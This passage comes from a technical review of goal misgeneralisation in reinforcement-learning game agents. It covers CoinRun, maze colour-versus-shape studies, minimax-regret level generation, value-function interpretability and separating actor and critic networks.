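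Because even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, the researchers measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin probably had some influence on the policy. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. This agrees with the two-feature calculation, in which rare exceptions eventually shift the value from the wall to the coin.

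Making the proxy less precise was less effective. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and enlarged that region step by step. The agents improved as the region grew, but still used location as a proxy until it was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner brings the agent close to the cheese in all of these levels, whereas running to the end of a CoinRun level fails outright when the coin is in the middle.

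Another game rewarded agents for opening chests, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so agents did well by collecting every key they could find. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys made an easy proxy because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

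As described earlier, the CoinRun agent's critic valued the end wall, while its policy kept running right. This mismatch was consistent. The critic ignored the coin across 950 images from different stages of levels, and the agent ran through the permeable wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. An experimenter who measured only the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. The actor and critic shared their convolutional layers and had separate layers on top, so the two proxies developed from largely the same representation.

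### Colour, shape and the random seed

In these games, the proxy was a location or a useful tool. Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual features, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that such networks favour colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a less general explanation. They first noticed that the comparison was uneven, because shrinking the image to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel input made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems only about a fifth. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes and let them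 train more than 1,000 agents.

The first hundred agents differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. All learned to reach a yellow line. Most then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem.

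This happens because a computer stores an image as a red, a green and a blue channel, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line with either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel has difficulty detecting a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both objects, and it tends to choose the line. Which channel an agent uses depends on the seed.

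To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another hundred agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The arbitrary choice of channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

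Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experimenter who repeated the training ten times would have about a 2% chance of getting such an agent. A few training runs can therefore show what usually happens, but they reveal little about rare outcomes.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

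*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the largest study of how training history shapes such preferences. Its agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. The colours were black, red and blue, and the shapes were cross, diamond, plus and ring, giving 12 possible goals. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

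The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each goal, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different one of eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

For testing, they added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes per pair and counted how often it reached each object first, or reached neither within 200 steps. These counts measure the preferences shown by the policy, not the critic's estimates.

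Nothing in training required an agent to choose consistently between objects it had never seen together. To find out whether the agents did so anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In this model, the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B)\big)$$

up to a choice of scale. This works only if preferences fit together. An agent that usually chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses would have no accurate set of scores. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted which object it would choose more often in the remaining quarter. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents' choices were therefore coherent enough that a single number per object captures most of them.

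Averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature shows which features the agents learned to value. Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. But whether shape outweighed colour depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

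Agents trained in two stages generally kept values from the first stage after the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward for the last 3 million steps. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

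When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second goal, and they valued the second goal's new feature less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This is similar to blocking in animal conditioning. Brown and Young link it to gradient starvation, since an agent that already approaches red objects makes few errors that could teach it about crosses. Some learning curves are consistent with this. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but it sometimes didn't drop when the new goal contained a feature the agent already pursued.

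Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it belonged to the second goal than to the first. When the goals shared no features, reversing their order had no strong effect.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences from the sequence of goals alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, the latent variables $w$, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

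An object is a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. Its value is

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw$$

The saliency matrix $S$ determines how readily each feature gains value. Its off-diagonal entries allow training on one feature to change the value of another, which the researchers had observed and call feature confusion. In a maze with a single object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v)$. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, it reaches $a$ first with probability

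$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The simulation then trains $w$ by gradient ascent. If $p=\sigma(v)$ is the probability of reaching the goal, the quantity to maximise is

$$J=p+\tau h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy term $h$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so a larger $\tau$ makes the simulated agent less reliable. Without a distractor, the gradient is

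$$\nabla_wJ=(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The factor multiplying $S^{\top}\phi$ is a single number, so training can move $w$ only along that direction. Training stops when $v=1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so the goal's value ends at about 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time.

The choices of $w$ that give the goal this value form a hyperplane, and $S^{\top}\phi$ is perpendicular to it. Training therefore moves $w$ from its starting point $w_0$ to the nearest point on the hyperplane:

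$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

This is a projection, and a second stage of training starts where the first ended and projects $w$ onto the second goal's hyperplane. The second stage doesn't change the components of $w$ in other directions, which is how the model explains why early values persist.

If $w$ starts at zero, another object $\phi'$ ends up with the value

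$$v(\phi')=\frac1\tau\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2}$$

The matrix $SS^{\top}$ thus measures how similar two objects are for this kind of training. Suppose there is one shape feature with saliency 2 and one colour feature with saliency 1, so $S=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The goal has both features, so $\phi=(1,1)$, $S^{\top}\phi=(2,1)$ and $\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2=5$. For an object that shares only the shape, $\phi'=(1,0)$ and $\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi=4$, so it gets 4/5 of the goal's value. An object that shares only the colour gets 1/5. These fractions follow the formula $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ derived earlier for the wall and the coin, with saliency in place of activation scale.

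The table below uses the same numbers to show what happens over two stages. Every shape has a saliency of 2, every colour has a saliency of 1, and the trained goal's value counts as 1. An object's value is the sum of the values of its two features.

| Training | Cross | Diamond | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
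| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the agent values both objects fully, because the two goals share no feature and so training on one does not affect the other. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, a red cross starts with a value of 0.20 because of its colour. The agent learns the remaining 0.80, split between shape and colour in the ratio 4 to 1. The cross shape therefore ends at 0.64, compared with 0.80 if the red cross comes first. Blocking is strongest in the last row, where the shape already supplies most of the value, so red gains only 0.04.

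Brown and Young fitted the saliencies by adjusting $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value for the latent variables (57 numbers in all) until the simulated preferences matched the agents' real choices as closely as possible. In the fitted $SS^{\top}$, the diagonal entry is 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red and blue are both more salient than the diamond, so shape does not always outweigh colour. In the model, the cross shape receives about two thirds of the value that training on a red cross adds, but the diamond shape receives only 44% of the value that training on a red diamond adds. This matches the difference between the two agents described above.

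The fitted matrix also produces stronger blocking than the simple example. If each stage runs to the end, the formula gives the cross shape a value of 1.63 after training on a red cross alone, but only 0.28 if training on a red diamond came first. Some off-diagonal entries are also large, so training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which no agent encountered in training, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

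### How much the order of training explains

To find out which parts of the model matter, Brown and Young compared it with simpler or different versions. They measured each version's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, which is zero for perfect predictions. The last column below is for a harder test, in which they fitted each model only to agents with one training stage and then applied it to agents with two.

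| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Adds interactions between features, but no feature confusion | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| No feature confusion | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

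The model that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full one, which confirms that earlier training matters. It is less clear from these figures whether the order matters. The order-blind model does almost as well as the full one when fitted to all the agents, and in cross-validation the gap between them is smaller than the standard error of either. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. The study's design is probably one reason, because in half of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, the two goals have no feature in common, so order should make little difference. The gap between the full and order-blind models is wider in the last column, where the models cannot adapt to the two-stage data.

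The model could also be improved. Fitting the value of every feature separately for each agent, which requires testing that agent first, gives an error of 0.1247. Fitting a separate value for every object lowers the error to 0.0921. The difference suggests that some agents responded to combinations of colour and shape that a sum of two feature values cannot express. If we ignore how often an agent reaches neither object, the model identifies the preferred object in 79% of pairs that are not near-ties.

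The main weakness of the study is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that having many similar training histories serves much the same purpose as repeating runs. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, such as the overall influence of crosses, but less convincing for examples that rest on single agents, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse an agent's preference between two objects.

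All 298 agents also used the same small convolutional network design, the same algorithm (PPO) and the same kind of maze. Their preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with another convolutional network and other images, so neither result supports a general rule about colour and shape. The method could apply to other networks, but each would need its own saliency matrix, estimated from trained agents. Nobody has shown that a matrix fitted to one network or task predicts the preferences of another. The researchers mention DQN agents and longer sequences of training as cases still to be tested.

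### Searching for levels where the proxy fails

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which proxy to look for. Someone training an agent for practical use may not know, and then cannot decide which unusual levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a training method that searches for such levels without requiring anyone to specify the proxy.

The method relies on regret, which is the difference between the best return that any policy could achieve in a level and the return of the current policy. If $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true reward $R$, then

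$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Running to the wall has no regret when the coin is there, but high regret when it is elsewhere. An algorithm called the adversary searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on them. As long as the agent ignores the coin, levels with the coin in unusual places should keep appearing.

Regret is a better objective for the adversary than a low score, because an adversary that looked for low scores could fill the training set with unsolvable levels. Those levels have zero regret, since even the best possible policy fails in them.

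A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. In a maze where the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top left corner, a level with cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere within reach, the level is distinguishing, because an agent could go to the corner and stay there. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets zero true return, so the level is non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese therefore provides a training signal only if the agent can still reach it.

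The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, and training produces some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy perfectly, because such a policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, for an average loss of at most $\alpha$. If a share $\beta$ of the deployment levels is distinguishing by a margin $C$, the policy's average return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. For example, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, a policy that always pursues the proxy meets the training standard, but it loses more than 0.45 in deployment if 90% of the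 levels there are distinguishing by a margin of 0.5.

The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on inductive biases, about which the theorem makes no assumptions.

Under the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mix of the levels the adversary can choose. This is because, if the agent can observe everything about its level, some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is then zero, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels. Conversely, any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible mix has a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable.

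These guarantees require that the agent can train on the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them, although designers are most likely to have overlooked something in unusual levels. The adversary must also find the levels with the highest regret, but if it comes close, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to its error. If the agent cannot observe everything relevant, every policy may have some unavoidable regret. Suppose no policy can keep its regret below 0.3 in some mix of levels. Reducing regret in other levels from 0.3 to zero then does not improve worst-case regret, so the agent may keep pursuing a proxy there.

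### How far the method works in practice

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested the idea in three gridworlds. In one, cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish, and reaching a dish without cheese ended the game with no reward. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

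The dish and the cheese would have been equally easy to learn about, so the researchers repeated the dish's position in six input channels and gave the cheese one. By the earlier linear calculation, the dish's six equal copies would together receive 6/7 of the value. The repetition made the dish an especially easy proxy to learn and produced a clearer failure for the method to correct.

The researchers compared ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels with two versions of the adversary, PLR and ACCEL. PLR stores training levels with high estimated regret and replays them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels that have high regret. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact maximum with an algorithm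 written for each game.

Ordinary training failed in the corner and keys games until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. About 1% was enough in the dish game, and Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% helped greatly in CoinRun. The share needed therefore varies at least tenfold between simple games, so it is difficult to choose in advance. Training for much longer made the ordinary method only slightly more robust in the dish game.

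Every version with an adversary succeeded in the corner game when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The adversary had found the rare levels and greatly increased their share of training.

This version also failed when no distinguishing levels occurred at all. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls or the mouse's starting point, for example, but could not move the cheese away from the corner. In a separate experiment, the researchers allowed changes that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and ACCEL could then prevent the failure without any such levels in the original mix. The method therefore needs a source of levels varied enough to separate the goal from the proxy, even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

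The practical regret estimate caused a more serious problem in the keys game, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so its best past result there underestimates what is possible. The level's estimated regret is then low, and the adversary passes over levels the agent needs. ACCEL avoided this failure when it used exact regret, but computing the maximum return meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. Few realistic tasks allow such a calculation, so the method's usefulness outside small games depends on better estimates of what an ideal agent could achieve.

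## What learned reward and value functions in games respond to

In the maze experiments, researchers inferred an agent's values from the objects it chose. A critic or reward model outputs a number for every situation instead of making choices. Researchers can trace which parts of the screen contribute to that number, then check the result by editing the screen or the network. In 2020, researchers did this for the value function of an agent trained on CoinRun.

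Their agent saw one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and had no memory. A single network turned the image into nine action outputs and one value output, so the actor and the critic shared every layer but the last. They trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Since the only reward was a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, the value output estimated the probability of completing the level, discounted slightly for the time needed. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

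### Attribution and matrix factorisation

The group divided the value among a hidden layer's activations instead of among pixels. Call these activations $h$ and the layers after them $F$, so that $V(s)=F(h)$. A gradient reflects only tiny changes, so it can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose $F(h)=10\min(h_1+h_2,1)$, where $h_1$ detects the wall and $h_2$ the coin, and both equal 1. A small change in either leaves the output at 10, so both gradients are zero.

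The method of integrated gradients instead scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up what each one contributes on the way:

$$\text{attr}_j=h_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(\alpha h)\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_j\text{attr}_j=F(h)-F(0)$$

In the example, the output rises to 10 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there, so the wall and the coin each get an attribution of 5. But painting out only the coin would leave the output at 10 because the wall is still there. An attribution map can therefore highlight a coin in a frame where removing it has no effect.

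The hidden layer had 32 channels, each a grid of activations covering the screen, and 32 separate maps would be hard to read. The group reduced them to a few with non-negative matrix factorisation. They collected attributions from a few thousand frames in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel, and looked for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

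$$M\approx GB$$

Each row of $B$ is a combination of channels, and $G$ records how much each combination contributed at each position. Because attributions can be negative, the group put the positive and negative parts in separate rows of $M$. In practice, each combination was almost entirely one channel.

The group labeled each combination by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Four combinations corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. These labels are approximate. For example, the coin combination also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which the game displays when the agent is moving right at full speed.

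### What the CoinRun value function used

Coins usually contributed positively to the value, while enemies and buzzsaws contributed negatively. In one frame the group hand-picked as an illustration, ten channel-position pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. The group suggests that the network identified objects from small arrangements of pixels.

Some of the critic's errors fit this explanation. The group searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one such moment, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin detector. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent, coloured grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw detector. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

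Attributions sometimes had an unexpected sign, such as a positive contribution from a buzzsaw detector. The group's best guess was that when features are correlated, different combinations of attributions can produce the same value. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. A negative attribution to a wall therefore need not mean that walls predict lower reward. The same ambiguity arises in the critic $aw+bc$ discussed earlier.

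To test their labels, the group edited the network. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws in the hidden layer, multiplying the activations by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. They built this step into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed by hitting each kind of object.

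| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. But removing the buzzsaw direction raised buzzsaw failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the procedure made the agent at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered. A list of features found by attribution can therefore be correct but incomplete.

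The edits also test the policy more directly than the value function, because they changed a layer that both outputs share and the group measured collisions, which depend on the agent's actions. They show that the buzzsaw direction affects behaviour, but the evidence that it lowers the value comes mostly from the attributions. The evidence that the coin raises the value is weaker still, since the published edits removed only buzzsaws and left-moving enemies. The misidentified yellow-brown shape suggests that the coin detector can raise the value by a few points, but it is a single case. Langosco and colleagues found no discernible effect when they removed the coin from their critic's input.

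### The diversity hypothesis

The third of the network's five convolutional layers located objects and was easy to interpret, but the group found little they could interpret in the layers before and after it. CoinRun randomises the positions of objects, but it has few visual patterns and few rules. The group had also found that they could interpret nothing unless the network trained on many random levels.

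These observations led to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training situations vary enough at that level. A network gains nothing from features that work outside its training set unless the training situations are too diverse to memorise.

The group tested the hypothesis by training networks on fixed sets of levels. When a network trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, and the features behind it responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The network seemed to have memorised how many steps remained.

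The group trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently judged what share of each network's eight main features were interpretable, meaning they responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table averages their results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
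| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so training performance gave no sign of these differences.

Networks trained on more levels generally had more interpretable features. This supports the hypothesis, but the group still called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective: two researchers rating the same network, trained on 100 levels, judged 52.5% and 8.75% of its features interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value curves, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Retraining the network with randomly generated object images should have made its early layers easier to visualise, but the group saw no improvement.

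Even if the hypothesis is right, a network's interpretable features may not be the intended ones. All 100,000 levels had the coin at the end, so training on more levels like these could teach a network to detect coins and walls reliably without teaching it which of the two earns the reward.

Two later studies applied related tools to other agents, though neither replicates the 2020 CoinRun study. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents on CoinRun, including a DQN and a PPO agent, using heat maps of the image regions that influenced their outputs. Each agent saw only ten levels, a tenth of the smallest set in the 2020 study, so the comparison cannot test what happens as diversity grows. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a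 DQN trained on a simple task. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few active features, and some of the DQN's features were interpretable.

### Why a critic needs to know which level it is in

Discounting makes value depend on how far away the reward is, so the network trained on 100 levels could predict value better by estimating how many steps remained. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, another Procgen game. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and the agent should move right in both, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A trained PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue level in 50.

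Reaching the goal earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.999, which is common for these games, the opening screen has a value of $10\times0.999^{24}\approx9.76$ in the short level and $10\times0.999^{50}\approx9.51$ in the long one. The rest of the level is off screen, so the critic can predict the right value for each only if it recognises the level, for instance from its background. Once an agent nearly always reaches the goal, most of what its critic still has to learn is differences like this. The policy doesn't need to distinguish the levels, because the best action is the same in both.

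If the actor and critic share a representation, training the critic makes that representation encode backgrounds, and the policy may come to depend on them too. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the actor and critic separate networks. Earlier attempts to separate them had failed because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and the policy network had relied on the value loss to learn useful features. So Raileanu and Fergus also trained the policy network to predict the advantage of each action. In the Ninja example, the advantage of moving right should be about the same in both levels, because advantage compares actions within one situation and depends less on the remaining distance.

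They called this method DAAC. A second version, IDAAC, adds a small network trained to predict which of two frames from the same run came first, and trains the policy's representation to make that prediction impossible. The representation then cannot contain the number of remaining steps.

The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of Procgen's 16 games and tested them on new levels. With PPO's test score set to 100, DAAC scored 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), an earlier method with separate networks, scored 152.2. But PPG scored higher than DAAC on the training levels, 144.5 to 131.0.

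Across PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those with less accurate critics did better on new levels, but this correlation does not show that an accurate critic harms the policy. Training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and also helps the policy learn more general skills. A comparison on four games with the training levels held fixed is more informative. DAAC did better on new levels than a version whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages, and than a version that predicted advantages but kept a single shared network.

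The critics' value estimates also fit the explanation. On one Ninja level, the estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line from start to finish, much like that of the 2020 network trained on 100 CoinRun levels. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. After training on 200 levels, DAAC's policy generalised well, but its critic's estimate still rose almost in a straight line. Separating the policy and value networks had protected the policy from the critic's memorisation but had not stopped the critic from memorising.

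Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that memorisation in the critic is itself a problem. They measured it with a quantity called stiffness. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the value loss on state $s$, the stiffness between two states is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\rho(s,s')=\frac{g_s^{\top}g_{s'}}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_{s'}\|}$$

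High stiffness between two states means that a small training step on one also reduces the error on the other. Stiffness near zero means that the critic has to learn each state separately. In PPG agents, average stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200. With a fixed number of training steps, more levels mean fewer samples from each, so the critic relies more on memorising individual states. This is consistent with the results of Raileanu and Fergus, whose range begins at 200 levels, where Moon and colleagues' range ends.

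Moon and colleagues first tried limiting the critic with either a lower discount factor or a penalty on large outputs. Both improved scores, but the value estimates levelled off too early. Their method, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), returns to a shared network and trains the critic less often. The policy learns from new data over several rounds, while a penalty discourages changes in the critic's outputs. The critic then learns from all the stored data at once, while a similar penalty discourages changes in the policy. The critic's estimates stayed below the true values early in training and caught up later, and its stiffness was higher than PPG's.

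On new Procgen levels, DCPG averaged 184.5 against 160.3 for PPG, with PPO again at 100. A version that also learned to predict how the game changes from one frame to the next averaged 202.2. These averages depend heavily on a few games. On BigFish, DCPG raised the score from PPO's 3.4 to 23.1, which accounts for about 36 of the 84.5 points by which DCPG beats PPO. On CoinRun, DCPG scored 8.5 and PPO 8.8. Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, because Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game, whereas Raileanu and Fergus adjusted the settings for each game. DAAC scored 136.7 in Moon and colleagues' tests.

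In another test, Moon and colleagues gave DCPG a separate critic, trained as intensively as PPG's, to calculate advantages, so the delayed critic affected only the policy's representation. The agent still generalised better than PPG, so at least part of the benefit came from better features for the policy.

### What separate actors and critics encode

These studies infer what a representation contains from test scores and the critic's forecasts. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured it. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

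$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They computed it between an agent's representation $Z$ and four other quantities: the identity $L$ of the training level; the return $V$ that the agent went on to receive; the action $A$ it took between one frame and the next; and the next frame's representation $Z'$. The table compares PPO agents with separate networks to PPO agents with a shared one, across the Procgen games.

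| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | Predicting the return | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Telling which action the agent took | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Telling whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain this specialisation with an imaginary assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The actor needs only two internal states, one for good parts and one for defective parts. The critic needs the number of parts left, which depends on the level. An actor given only the critic's information could not distinguish good parts from defective ones, so its best policy would be to reject every part. A shared representation with limited capacity may therefore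 have to leave out information that the actor or the critic needs.

They also prove a bound on how much an agent's average return can drop between its training levels and the full range of levels:

$$\text{drop}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the actor's representation, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and returns never exceed $D/2$ in absolute value. If returns are at most 10 in absolute value and there are 200 levels, the bound is $2\sqrt{I(Z_A;L)}$. An actor whose representation identifies each of 200 equally common levels has $I=\ln200\approx5.3$, so its return can drop by up to 4.6 points. With $I=1$, the drop is at most 2 points. The bound therefore guarantees a small drop when the representation carries little information about the level, but it does not show that the drop will be large when the representation carries more.

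The researchers measured how much of the available information each network kept by dividing the information in its representation by the information in the frames. A shared PPO representation kept 65% of the level information, between the separate actor's 52% and the separate critic's 88%. This result agrees with Raileanu and Fergus's explanation. It also adds to the maze study by Halvagal and colleagues, who concluded that the actor's training signal dominated a shared PPO representation. In Procgen, the shared representation kept noticeably more level information than the separate actor's did.

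The separate actor's information about the return also increased, even though nothing trained it to predict value. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have learned to extract this information from the advantages, which the critic helps to calculate. Or the critic's influence on the advantages might have steered the agent into situations whose frames contain more information about the return. They favour the second explanation for PPO because the amount of this information in the frames increased, while the share that the actor kept barely changed, from 89.3% to 90.1%. However, a share near 90% had little room to rise, so better extraction might have been hard to detect. If they are right, a critic can affect which features an actor learns even when the two share no weights.

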